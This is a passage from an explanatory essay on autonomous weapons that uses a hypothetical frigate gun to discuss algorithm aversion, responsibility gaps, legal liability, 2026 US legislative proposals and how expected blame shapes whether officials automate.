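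This ratio implies a value of *k*. Suppose self-driving cars replace human drivers, preventing *H* deaths from human error and adding *M* deaths from machine error. Someone who accepts the change only if *H* is at least 4.5 times *M* counts one death from machine error as equal to 4.5 from human error. A fleet commander who applied the same ratio to the frigate would have *k* = 4.5, and would therefore keep manual control even in the example where an attack is likely.

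But part of the demand may come from pride in one's own driving. *How safe is safe enough* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three studies with 4,566 Americans. In the first, the median participant believed that 66 per cent of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as the participant did. Someone who drove that well would have about a third of the average accident rate, and would need a car three times as safe as the average driver to be as safe as they are at the wheel. If such a person demanded a car 4.5 times as safe as the average driver, the implied *k* would be only about 1.5. Only 11 per cent of participants would ride in a self-driving car that was 10 per cent safer than the average driver.

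People's pride in their own driving cannot fully explain why they want self-driving cars to be safer. In the third study by Shariff and colleagues, participants on average wanted a human driver for a ride-sharing company to be safer than 68 per cent of drivers, and a self-driving car to be safer than 79 per cent. Participants would not be driving in either case, so the gap suggests algorithm aversion. The researchers then told half the participants that most people overrate their own driving. This lowered participants' opinion of their own driving and the level of safety they required of human drivers, but the level they required of self-driving cars did not change significantly.

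Distrust of the safety figures may explain part of the gap. Liu, Wang and Vincent told Chinese students that a taxi driver or a self-driving car was as safe as the average driver. The students trusted the car less, and their lower trust, rather than stronger fear and dread, accounted for their lower acceptance of its risks. A person who suspects that the true risk is higher than stated can demand a wide margin even with *k* = 1.

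That suspicion can be reasonable. The engineer Philip Koopman says in the Science News article *When it comes to self-driving cars, what's safe enough?* that self-driving cars should have to be perhaps ten times safer than the average human driver before approval. Developers rely heavily on simulations, which leave out situations that nobody thought to include. Koopman's tenfold margin corrects for uncertain estimates, so it is not a *k* of 10. But waiting for proof of a large advantage can also lead to more deaths. Shariff and colleagues cite an estimate from RAND, an American research institute, that introducing cars as soon as they are 10 per cent safer, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years.

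### From the road to the frigate

A *k* of four or five, taken from road driving, could be too high for a warship. Someone who rejects a self-driving car can usually travel with a competent human driver instead. The frigate's operator has only one second left to fire, so insisting on a human often means having no effective defence. Ames and Fiske found that people exaggerate intended harms, which should lower *k* for missiles but not for bad drivers, because road deaths from human error are mostly accidents.

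The drone experiment also suggests that people penalise machines less in war, since most participants switched to the autonomous drone for a modest reduction in risk. But they were choosing for distant villagers and were in no danger themselves, whereas car passengers are usually choosing for themselves. Betrayal aversion weakens when people decide for others, so the same participants might want a much larger reduction in risk before switching if they were flying the helicopter.

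Uncertainty could justify a wider margin at sea than on the road. Self-driving cars travel in ordinary traffic every day, which builds up a record of their mistakes. The frigate's gun may never be used against a real missile, and its tests may not include the mix of helicopters, drones and jamming it will face in the strait. A commander who doubts the official estimate of *S* should ask what the tests left out and raise the estimate to account for it. Raising *k* instead would make automatic mode look worse by the same proportion however thorough the testing had been.

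## Who can be held responsible when an autonomous system errs?

When an automatic gun kills the wrong people, the public may blame the gun, its commanders and its makers. Some philosophers think none of them would deserve the blame. An accountability gap, which many authors call a "responsibility gap", is a case in which an autonomous system does harm and no person meets the usual conditions for blame or punishment.

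### The argument for a gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias set out the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People are normally responsible for an outcome only if they had some control over it and knew, or could have known, what they were causing. When an ordinary machine fails, somebody usually meets both conditions. The manufacturer is responsible if the operator followed the instructions, and the operator is responsible if not. But a machine that learns keeps changing its behaviour after it leaves the factory, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can fully predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept some harm for which nobody is responsible.

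Robert Sparrow applied this reasoning to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered, and looked for someone to hold responsible. The programmers may have warned the military that the system could attack the wrong targets, in which case the military accepted that risk. A system that learns may also do things its programmers neither intended nor foresaw, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commander who sent the aircraft could be blamed instead, since armies already hold officers responsible for shells that go astray. But if the aircraft chooses its own targets, the commander's order did not determine whom it bombed. The machine itself cannot be punished because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a war is fought justly only if someone can answer for wrongful deaths,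 and concluded that using such weapons is unethical.

### Testing each step

The first step is weak for the defences that navies and armies have actually used. The frigate's gun does not learn, and neither did the Patriot of 2003. People had written the criteria that led its computer to classify a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The Army had known about the clock error for two weeks before the deaths at Dhahran. In both cases somebody had relevant knowledge, but other people had control. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and it can arise without an autonomous machine.

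The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), goes further and denies that such weapons decide anything. They carry out targeting rules that people gave them, so whenever one kills, the decision to kill was made by whoever determined what kinds of people and objects it would target. This argument works well for shots that the rules were meant to produce, but less well for errors. The engineers who programmed the frigate's gun to shoot at missiles never decided that it should destroy a helicopter.

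The most obvious reply to the step about the commander is that commanders are responsible for risks they knowingly accept. The fleet commander in the first example cannot predict any particular shot, but knows that automatic mode puts friendly helicopters at greater risk. Someone who fires a rifle into the air over a town can't predict whom the bullet will hit either, but is still responsible if it kills somebody.

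However, a commander can be responsible for taking a risk without being to blame for the result. In that example, automatic mode can be expected to save more people than it kills, so an even-handed commander should choose it. If the gun then shoots down a helicopter, the commander owes the families an explanation but may have done nothing wrong. In the ceasefire example, automatic mode can be expected to kill more people than it saves, so a commander who chose it without good reason would deserve blame. The reply therefore closes the responsibility gap for bad decisions, but not for deaths that follow from good ones.

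Some philosophers think this remaining gap is harmless. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) that the important question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly, not whether someone is to blame for each death. John Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), even welcomed some gaps, because some choices wrong somebody whatever is decided, and leaving them to a machine can spare people guilt. The frigate's choice may be one of these. But guilt and the fear of it also make people careful. People who don't expect to answer for a false engagement have little personal reason to make sure the ship's identification equipment works.

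The argument for a responsibility gap also applies to a machine that fails to fire. If a learning system lets a missile through for reasons nobody could have foreseen, its programmers and commander had no more control than if it had shot down a friendly helicopter. Yet Sparrow's example and most of the debate concern wrongful killings by the machine. This is probably because relatives of sailors killed by the missile can blame the enemy, whereas relatives of the helicopter crew can blame only their own side. The gap may therefore make a self-inflicted loss seem worse even to people who weigh the deaths equally.

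### Is the gap larger than the one we already have?

Heller considers accountability gaps "significantly overstated" and sees no significant difference in criminal responsibility between human soldiers and autonomous weapons. Soldiers already kill people by mistake without committing a crime. A soldier may attack a vehicle sincerely believing it is an enemy tank, or a normally reliable cruise missile may malfunction and kill civilians. He thinks autonomous weapons raise a special concern only if they widen the existing gap, and he expects them to misidentify fewer targets than people do.

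Whether the accountability gap grows depends on how one measures it. Suppose human gunners wrongly kill ten people a year and courts hold someone responsible for one of those deaths. Automatic guns then replace the gunners and wrongly kill four people a year, and nobody is held responsible for any of them. The number of deaths without accountability falls from nine to four, but the share rises from 90 per cent to 100 per cent. Heller's argument is strong if the aim is to reduce the number of victims who get no justice. Someone who thinks a person must always be answerable for a weapon will care more about the share.

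The most direct reply came in 2025 from another lawyer, Marta Bo, in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (AWS stands for autonomous weapon systems). Bo agrees that an accountability gap already exists but rejects the idea that it must be accepted as inevitable. Bo attributes the gap partly to laws that mainly target intended harm and partly to governments' lack of will to pursue unintended harm. The word "mistake" can also hide failures in how an armed force chooses its targets. Bo quotes the legal scholar Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan, who describe how an analyst may feel that the commander demanded an unrealistically low casualty estimate, while the commander trusts the estimate, so each believes the deaths were somebody else's fault.

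Bo also doubts that anyone can make the comparison Heller's argument requires. Armed forces keep much of the relevant information secret, and statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. Tests of a machine's accuracy may not predict how it will perform in a new war. Human and machine errors are also hard to separate, because people choose the training data and the target profiles, and machines then influence people's decisions. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are a good example.

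These objections weaken Heller's forecast more than his principle. If human error can't be measured, nobody can show that autonomous weapons widen the accountability gap either. Bo argues more convincingly that the law's poor record of holding human soldiers accountable is a reason to improve it for both soldiers and autonomous weapons.

### What criminal law requires

Most of the deaths the fleet commander has to consider fall outside the law of war crimes. A sailor who fails to stop an enemy missile does not commit a war crime against the rest of the crew. Shooting down a friendly helicopter by mistake is normally a matter for military discipline, because the law of war crimes mainly protects civilians, prisoners and the wounded rather than protecting soldiers from their own side's mistakes. War crimes become a serious question only if a civilian aircraft is shot down.

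Even then, prosecutors would have to prove a guilty state of mind (the mental element). The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians, or to launch an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. A crew that sincerely mistakes an airliner for an attacking fighter commits neither crime. A commander who only switched a gun to automatic weeks earlier is even further from intending the deaths.

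Bo expects courts to move towards asking what risks a person knew about or could have foreseen. Recklessness, the conscious taking of an unjustified risk, is one such standard. If the relief flights in the ceasefire example are civilian, a commander who chose automatic mode, knowing that it could be expected to cost more lives than it saved, could be guilty of recklessness. In the first example the same choice would probably be lawful. But a court cannot call a risk unjustified without comparing the two kinds of death, so judges applying this standard would in effect have to choose a *k*.

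Command responsibility seems to offer a way round the problem, because it punishes superiors for crimes they did not order. It has three main elements:

- the superior had effective control over subordinates who committed a crime;
- the superior knew, or should have known, that they were committing it or about to commit it;
- the superior failed to take reasonable measures to prevent the crime or have it punished.

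The first element causes the difficulty, because a gun is not a subordinate in the legal sense and can't commit a crime. The commander might be responsible for failing to prevent a crime if the supervising sailor deliberately let the gun fire on a civilian aircraft, but if the sailor made an honest mistake, there is no crime for the commander to answer for. Bo observes that many people nonetheless regard the commander's responsibility as a complete solution to the gap.

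Bo thinks prosecutors will increasingly prosecute omissions, because people who work with autonomous weapons will mostly supervise them. On the frigate, a sailor would be charged with failing to halt the gun. This reverses the usual pattern, in which shooting down a helicopter is an act and letting a missile through is an omission. If omission bias influences judges, they may treat the supervisor more leniently than an operator who pressed the button, though the supervisor's explicit duty to watch the gun should reduce the difference. Judges would also have to decide whether the sailor had time to recognise the error and halt the gun, which may have been impossible within two seconds.

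There is little case law on these questions. When Bo wrote, no court had tried anyone for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI-enabled targeting system. The international lawyer Paola Gaeta, whom Bo cites, has questioned whether an attack caused by a system's failure even counts as the act of the person using it.

Armed forces can discipline people on much less evidence than a criminal court needs to convict them. American military law punishes negligent dereliction of duty, which requires no intention to harm anyone, and the Navy can remove a captain without a trial, as it did with the captain of the *Truman*. Someone can therefore lose their career over an automatic gun's error even if no criminal court could convict them. Whether that is fair depends on how much control they had.

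### Who pays?

A state can be held responsible even when no individual is. Under international law, a state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces, and the victims' government does not have to identify a guilty officer. After the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran brought a case against the United States at the International Court of Justice. In a 1996 settlement, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without accepting legal liability. Similar payments could follow an error by a fully automatic gun, because they do not depend on anyone's state of mind. Such payments provide money and some acknowledgement, but they do not settle who was to blame. They also do not help a country's own sailors and pilots, since a state does not bring international claims against itself.

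Suing the United States in its own courts is harder. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows people to sue the government for negligence, but excludes claims arising from combatant activities in time of war. Relatives of people killed on the airliner sued both the government and companies that had helped make the Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected both sets of claims. It reasoned that in combat the military owes no duty of reasonable care to the people against whom it directs force, even if it chooses the wrong target by mistake. It also reasoned that letting the families sue the manufacturers would indirectly create the duty that Congress had excluded.

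In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court held that American service members cannot sue the government for injuries that arise out of their service. The rule applies equally to a pilot shot down by a Patriot and to a sailor killed because Phalanx did not fire. The weapon's maker is the next possible defendant, but *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) protects a contractor from claims about a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that only the contractor knew about.

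The widow of the US Navy pilot killed in 2003 sued Raytheon, which made the Patriot. A federal court in Massachusetts dismissed the case in 2008 after the government invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. Secrecy can therefore prevent anyone from being held responsible, even if somebody was negligent and the law would allow a claim. Courts have disagreed about how far contractors share the government's immunity, particularly when a contractor has broken military instructions.

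Suppose the frigate is American. The main possibilities are then as follows.

| Route | Gun shoots down an American helicopter | Gun shoots down a foreign airliner | Missile gets past the gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| War crimes trial of the defenders | Normally impossible | Needs proof of a guilty state of mind | Impossible |
| Claim by one state against another | None | Possible against the United States | Possible against the attacker |
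| Suit against the US government | Barred by *Feres* | Barred in combat, as in *Koohi* | Barred by *Feres* |
| Suit against the gun's maker | Difficult | Rejected in *Koohi* | Difficult |
| Military discipline | Possible | Possible | Possible |

When Americans are killed by their own side's errors, the law treats the two kinds of loss much more equally than the debate about war crimes suggests. The helicopter crew's families have little legal recourse, and the sailors' families have barely more. In both cases, people are held to account mainly through discipline, which depends heavily on those who administer it.

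### The moral crumple zone

The gap may also be less common than its opposite, in which someone takes more blame than they deserve. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the nearest operator, who may have had little control over what happened, protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

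Elish drew on the history of aviation, where, as Bo recounts, automated systems gradually took over control of flight but responsibility still centred on the pilot. When technology that others had presented as foolproof failed, the nearest operators took the blame. Bo sees a similar tendency in some cases involving automated vehicles.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software failed to recognise in time that a person was crossing the road. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but they charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The driver was partly at fault, because investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone. But Uber had also designed a job in which one person had to watch a car that usually drove itself, and people are bad at staying alert in such jobs.

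The frigate's operator could be in this position in either mode. In automatic mode, the operator can press a button to halt the gun but has almost no time to do so. In manual mode, the operator formally decides but may have no independent way to check the computer's advice. Bo cites a report on Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as possible targets, in which one source described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing. Requiring such approvals may only determine who will be blamed, even though it seems to close the accountability gap.

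The military cases do not show that operators usually take the blame for a system's failure. The Patriot crews were not disciplined over the US Navy jet, and criticism over the *Gettysburg* fell mainly on its captain. Elish's examples show that a crumple zone can form, but a few famous accidents can't show how often it does.

### Naming someone in advance

Governments could reduce both problems by deciding who will answer for what before a weapon is used. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also requires those who authorise or operate these weapons to take appropriate care and follow the law of war. But the phrase about human judgment has never been clearly defined, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons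 Rules* (2026), so an inquiry could find the level of judgment appropriate or inappropriate after almost any accident.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make the requirement more precise in its draft of the annual defence bill. Under the draft, weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". People must be able to supervise and stop a system, and the system must record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Georgia, told Small Wars Journal (2026) that Congress was responding to concern about civilian deaths "without any clear human decision-maker in the chain".

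Substantial parts of the text came from Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill defines ultimate human responsibility as a person's ability to understand the weapon's situation, to supervise or stop it, and to ensure that its use is lawful. This mostly defines control. It would help to satisfy Matthias's two conditions, but it doesn't establish who is responsible if several people had that ability and none of them used it.

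The bill requires the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to certify any weapon that can select and engage targets without human supervision before the Pentagon fields it. The Director must certify that the weapon allows for ultimate human responsibility and has passed tests of its safety and reliability. Heller similarly prefers "meaningful human certification" to "meaningful human control". The certification rule would not cover the frigate's gun while a sailor supervises it. The bill also states that it does not prohibit supervised systems designed to intercept incoming threats.

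Kelly's proposed collection of incident reports would follow aviation safety practice, where people report errors so that others can learn from them. It would include cases where a system chose the wrong target but nobody fired. Operators could also report doubts about a weapon without fear of reprisal. This approach might prevent more deaths than punishment would, because a sailor who expects punishment has a reason to keep quiet about a near miss. Such reports would also give commanders a better estimate of *S*.

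Senator Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, comes closer to naming a person. It has a clause on "accountable individuals" for each system and would give the Pentagon 90 days to issue rules for a clear chain of command. It also covers weapons that only recommend targets, so it could apply to a computer that advises a human operator.

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The committee approved its bill 18–9, but in July the Senate failed to begin debate on it, in a 50–46 vote (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). That month the House narrowly passed its own version, which separately requires updates to the policy on autonomous weapons (Inside Unmanned Systems, *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*). On 3 December, Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert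 Shutdown, Fund Military* that Senate leaders planned to combine the defence bill with a spending measure and might release the text within days. It was still uncertain whether the provisions on autonomous weapons would survive.

International rules are further away. In November 2026, a review conference of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the countries did not commit to binding rules. Seven of them had proposed negotiating limits on machines' ability to kill without human control or accountability, but the convention works by consensus, so any country can block an agreement.

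### Refusing to sign, or hiding behind the machine

Uncertainty about responsibility gives officials two opposite incentives. A fleet commander who expects to be blamed for the gun's errors may refuse to authorise automatic mode, because the order will be in the commander's name but the errors will be beyond their control. That refusal leads to more deaths when an attack is likely. A commander who expects people to blame the software may instead approve automatic mode too readily, which leads to more deaths when an attack is unlikely and many helicopters are flying.

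Naming a responsible person does not remove these incentives and may give them to different people. A test director who certifies a gun can be blamed for every helicopter it later shoots down, but few people would trace a sailor's death to a certificate the director withheld, so the director has a reason to delay. Once the gun is certified, the fleet commander can point to the certificate after an accident, and so has less reason to ask whether the tests included helicopters.

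## How does expected blame change what officials choose?

A test director who delays certifying a gun for fear of blame is practising blame avoidance, which means choosing the option that limits expected blame even when another would limit expected harm. A director who cares equally about helicopter crews and sailors may still act like someone with a very high or very low *k* if only one kind of death would end the director's career.

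*The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (Weaver, 1986) argues that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Politicians therefore keep awkward choices off the agenda, pass them to others, find scapegoats, or join the popular side. A fleet commander could do the same by never raising the question of whether to set the gun to automatic, leaving that decision to each captain, blaming the manufacturer, or switching to automatic once every other commander has.

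Christopher Hood, another political scientist, groups such behaviour into three strategies. The first is to manage the story. A commander might say nothing in public about the gun's mode and then, if there is a false engagement, stress how little time the crew had. The second is to shift responsibility, for instance by requiring an operator to press the button so that the operator is blamed for any mistake. The third is to choose policies that are hard to criticise, such as leaving the gun as the previous commander left it or following the manufacturer's recommended setting.

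Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) distinguish between avoiding blame in anticipation of an event and in reaction to it. Of these strategies, managing the story mostly happens after people have died, whereas moving responsibility and choosing a safe policy can change who dies. Deflecting blame afterwards may not work. *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?* (Miller and Reeves, 2022) found in survey experiments that elected executives who accepted blame in a crisis kept more public support than those who deflected it. An officer has less to gain from accepting blame, since an admission that impresses voters could also be evidence at a court-martial.

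### Accountability and the status quo

In *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims*, Tetlock and Boettger (1994) asked participants how acceptable a drug was for the American market. Participants were especially unwilling to accept risk when the drug was not yet on sale and when they felt accountable. If the new drug posed a moderate or high risk, accountable participants were especially likely to delay the decision or pass it to someone else, even though the drug would save many more people than it killed.

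Accountable participants thought about the problem in more complex ways and still avoided deciding, so carelessness does not explain their avoidance. Tetlock and Boettger suggest that loss aversion and blame avoidance reinforce each other when a change would harm identifiable people. Earlier experiments had found a preference for the status quo among people who answered to nobody, so having to answer to an audience seems to strengthen an existing tendency.

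A gun that no crew has used in automatic mode resembles the drug that is not yet on sale. A commander who asks for another study of helicopter traffic appears to have decided nothing, but the gun stays in manual mode while the study continues. In the example where an attack is likely, each patrol during that delay adds two expected deaths. If the fleet already uses automatic mode, the same reluctance to change would keep the gun in automatic mode, even during a ceasefire.

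### Blame after an attack

Missile hits also bring blame, and people may blame a commander even for a hit that was unlikely. In *A policy maker's dilemma*, McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther (2011) studied blame for failing to prevent terrorist attacks. Of 60 students, 55 per cent thought that, in principle, the US Department of Homeland Security should balance the likelihood of attacks against their consequences, and hardly any wanted it to concentrate on the attacks that would bring it the most blame.

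The likelihood of an attack hardly affected how much participants blamed the government for failing to stop it. In one study, 111 students rated the government's blame on a scale from 0 to 6. The average was 3.5 for an attack with a hijacked airliner and 2.9 for a truck bomb with the same results, even though the students thought terrorists were more likely to use a truck bomb. In a later study, blame closely followed how severe and how upsetting an attack seemed.

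Experts showed much the same pattern when McGraw and colleagues surveyed 293 members of a society for decision analysis, a field that teaches people to weight consequences by their probability. The analysts' budget priorities had a correlation of 0.63 with their ratings of blame but only 0.23 with their ratings of likelihood, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

In another study, some participants saw a ranking of the attacks by likelihood. The ranking shifted their budget priorities towards the likelier attacks, but it did not change their judgments of blame after an attack. Each group had only about 18 people, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect on blame. McGraw and colleagues also did not study policymakers, who have formal methods for analysing risk.

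They conclude that officials may be tempted to ignore likelihood and concentrate on the attacks that would upset people most. But an official who calculates carefully would still consider likelihood, because an attack that never happens brings no blame. Even a purely selfish commander should multiply the blame for a missile hit by its probability. The finding matters more because it means that a commander who rightly keeps manual control during a ceasefire cannot expect much sympathy if the one-in-thirty attack occurs, even though it was unlikely.

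Half of the students read that each attack would kill about 50 people and half that it would kill about 300, and the number made no difference to blame. People do respond to death tolls when they compare several attacks, but an inquiry usually examines one disaster. Blame may therefore depend more on how many disasters happen than on how many people die, which could distort even a careful calculation.

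Counting disasters rather than deaths would change the choice in the example where an attack is likely. Over 100 patrols, manual mode leads on average to 8.5 missile hits and 2 helicopter losses, and automatic mode to 1 missile hit and 12 helicopter losses. Automatic mode therefore causes more disasters (13 rather than 10.5) but fewer deaths (160 rather than 360). A commander who wanted to preside over as few disasters as possible would keep manual control. Counting disasters could also make automatic mode look too attractive, if most missile hits killed two or three sailors and a false engagement would bring down a full airliner.

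### Which mistakes people notice

Blame also depends on whether anyone can see that a different mode would have saved lives. For the frigate, the main possibilities are as follows.

| What happens | What outsiders can see | What remains uncertain or hidden |
|---|---|---|
| In automatic mode, the gun shoots down a helicopter | Wreckage, named victims and a log of the shot | Very little |
| In automatic mode, the gun destroys a missile | The interception | Whether an operator would have been too slow |
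| In manual mode, a missile hits | Dead sailors and a damaged ship | Whether automatic mode would have stopped it |
| In manual mode, the operator recognises a helicopter and holds fire | Nothing unusual | That automatic mode would have killed ten people |

The public sees both kinds of death but can more easily connect the helicopter deaths to the choice of mode. After a missile hit, experts can argue for years about whether the gun would have worked, as they did over the *Stark* and the *Hanit*. Successes are hard to see in either mode. Nobody can name the helicopter crew that an alert operator spared, or the sailors whom automatic mode saved, since nobody knows which missile the operator would have missed.

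This difference in visibility can produce a high *k* even if people mind both kinds of death equally. Suppose reviewers blame the commander equally for every death they trace to the gun's mode. They trace all the helicopter deaths to automatic mode, but they trace to manual mode only a quarter of the missile deaths that automatic mode would have prevented. A commander who wants to avoid blame will then act as if *k* were 4, and will sometimes keep manual control where a commander who weighed all the deaths equally would automate.

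Which mistakes become known also depends on who complains. Leaver (2009), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, modelled this with regulators who set electricity prices in American states. A regulator can be tough on a power company by starting a review to cut its revenue, or generous by doing nothing. A tough decision is right if the company's costs have fallen and wrong if they have risen. Only the company knows its true costs, and it publicises the mistake if the regulator was wrongly tough but keeps quiet if the regulator was wrongly generous.

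Regulators in the model want to do a good job, but they also want to look competent. Able regulators don't mind the scrutiny that follows a tough decision, because they are usually right. Less able ones expect to make more mistakes, so they make generous decisions to avoid scrutiny. If they were always generous, any tough decision would be proof of ability, and they would want to make some too. So they mix the two, and regulators as a whole are generous too often.

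The model predicts that regulators with longer terms, who have less reason to worry about their next job, will start more reviews when costs are falling. Leaver found this pattern in data from state regulators, along with lower household bills. In an earlier version of the paper, Leaver estimated that an extra year in office went with a saving of about $20 a year for the average household.

A fleet commander faces a similar situation if pilots and allied governments protest about every false engagement while nobody protests about excessive caution. In the first example, no missile comes on 90 per cent of patrols, so keeping the gun in manual mode never looks like a mistake on those patrols. But the comparison fails once a missile hits, because the sailors' families will protest, whereas the power company does not. Which choice avoids complaints also depends on who is watching. If ships' crews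 or members of the legislature complained whenever a commander refused to automate, a commander with little confidence in their own judgement would choose automatic mode.

### Following or overriding a computer

Many legal scholars expect algorithms to change officials' incentives, because an official who follows a computer's mistaken advice can blame the computer, while one who overrides correct advice must explain why. If both are true, officials will defer to computers even when they have good reason to doubt the advice.

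Survey experiments with more than 4,000 Americans tested how an algorithm's advice affects blame. Participants read about a judge who gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian. In some versions an algorithm had recommended probation, and in others it had recommended prison. Across the first two samples, participants blamed the judge about 9 points more on a 100-point scale for following the algorithm than for deciding alone, and about 6 points more for overriding it. In a third sample, neither difference was statistically significant. Following the algorithm therefore didn't protect the judge from blame, nor did the judge attract more blame by overriding it than by following it.

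Part of the explanation may be that some participants thought a judge who followed the algorithm had given up the duty to judge. Participants who trusted experts most blamed the judge about a third more for overriding the algorithm than those who trusted them least.

*The algorithm let them do it the algorithm helped them do it* reports a contrary result. In its scenarios, a decision in court, hiring, admissions or healthcare appeared to be biased. Participants held the human decision-maker less responsible when an AI system had contributed to the decision, and a human adviser's contribution reduced responsibility by about as much. The two sets of experiments differ on whether advice protects the person who follows it, but in both, an algorithm's advice had roughly the same effect as a human's. The results may differ because people think an adviser can introduce bias but see judging how dangerous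 a defendant is as the judge's job.

Officials respond to the blame they expect, which may differ from the blame they would receive. Albright found that in borderline cases in Kentucky, a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made a lenient bail decision about 50 per cent more likely. She suggests that judges expected the recommendation to take some of the blame if a defendant reoffended, though they may also have followed it because they found it informative. If Albright is right, the judges were relying on protection from blame, and the survey experiments suggest they might not get it.

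Mock malpractice cases provide stronger evidence that contradicting a machine is risky. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors. In one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain.

| What jurors learned about AI | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
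| Nothing | over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time. Jurors judged the radiologist somewhat less harshly when a computer made the mistake too, particularly if they knew how often the computer made such mistakes, and much more harshly when the computer got it right. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suspects that people tend to think AI gets everything right.

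Blame also depended on how the doctor used the AI. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports on an experiment with 282 mock jurors, in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. Nearly 75 per cent thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care if the radiologist read the scan only once, after receiving the AI's warning, compared with 53 per cent if the radiologist read it both before and after the warning.

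On the frigate, the closest equivalent is an operator in manual mode who holds fire when the computer reports a missile. If the computer is right, the log will show that the operator ignored a correct warning. The operator can't reduce the blame by looking twice, because there are only six seconds. An operator who understands this has a strong reason to press the button whenever the computer recommends it, which defeats the purpose of manual mode.

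But the radiology experiments tested only missed threats. No juror considered a doctor who accepted a false alarm and ordered a harmful operation, the medical counterpart of shooting down the helicopter. The judge's story has the same limitation because it covers releasing a dangerous driver but not imprisoning a harmless one. An operator who expects as much blame for trusting a false alarm as for ignoring a true one would have no general reason to defer to the computer.

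### When automatic mode becomes normal

Whether a doctor is blamed for disagreeing with a computer may depend on what other doctors do. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults to judge a physician whose decision had harmed a patient. They varied whether the AI had recommended standard or unusual care, and whether the physician had accepted the advice. Legal scholars had predicted that following unusual advice would increase liability, but Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, summarise the American evidence as showing that jurors are more likely to hold physicians liable for rejecting AI advice. They ran a further trial to test whether this also holds in countries where court-appointed experts decide such cases.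 Military inquiries are more like those courts than like juries, because officers with professional knowledge conduct them.

The blame for switching a gun to automatic will change as automatic mode spreads through a fleet. At first, a commander who gives that order departs from normal practice and must answer for any helicopter the gun shoots down. Once nearly every ship uses automatic mode, switching it off becomes the unusual act. A commander who did so to protect relief flights would have to explain a missile hit to reviewers who know that other ships' guns were ready. The *Hanit*'s electronics officer, who turned off defences without permission, received the harshest known sanction in that case.

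Expected blame can therefore delay automation for years and then make it hard to reverse, even if *E* and *S* stay the same. The shift may come when enough commanders have automated that the others feel safer following them, which is Weaver's bandwagon.

### Judging the result or the decision

Much of this follows from outcome accountability, which means judging people by how things turned out. A commander judged this way would answer for the dead helicopter crew. Process accountability means judging people by how well they made the decision, so the commander would instead answer for the estimates of *E* and *S*, the evidence behind them and the choice that followed.

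One commander's results are very weak evidence of whether the decision was good. In the first example, automatic mode saves an average of two lives per patrol, but most patrols in either mode end with no deaths, and a few end with ten or forty. An analyst comparing death tolls would need roughly 300 patrols in each mode to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A single frigate on continuous three-month patrols would take 75 years to complete 300.

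In their chapter on intelligence analysts, *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers set out the objections to each accountability system. Holding people responsible for results they could not control is unfair, and may lead them to copy one another or to keep defending a judgment they should have dropped. People can also manipulate the measure. Managers at the food company Heinz, whose bonuses depended on annual earnings growth, shifted the timing of shipments to produce that growth. A captain whose promotion depended on the share of threats intercepted could class harmless drones as threats.

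Under process accountability, people can learn to produce the paperwork for a careful decision without making one, and spend their effort on impressing superiors. A commander could choose the mode first and then adjust *E* and *S* to justify it.

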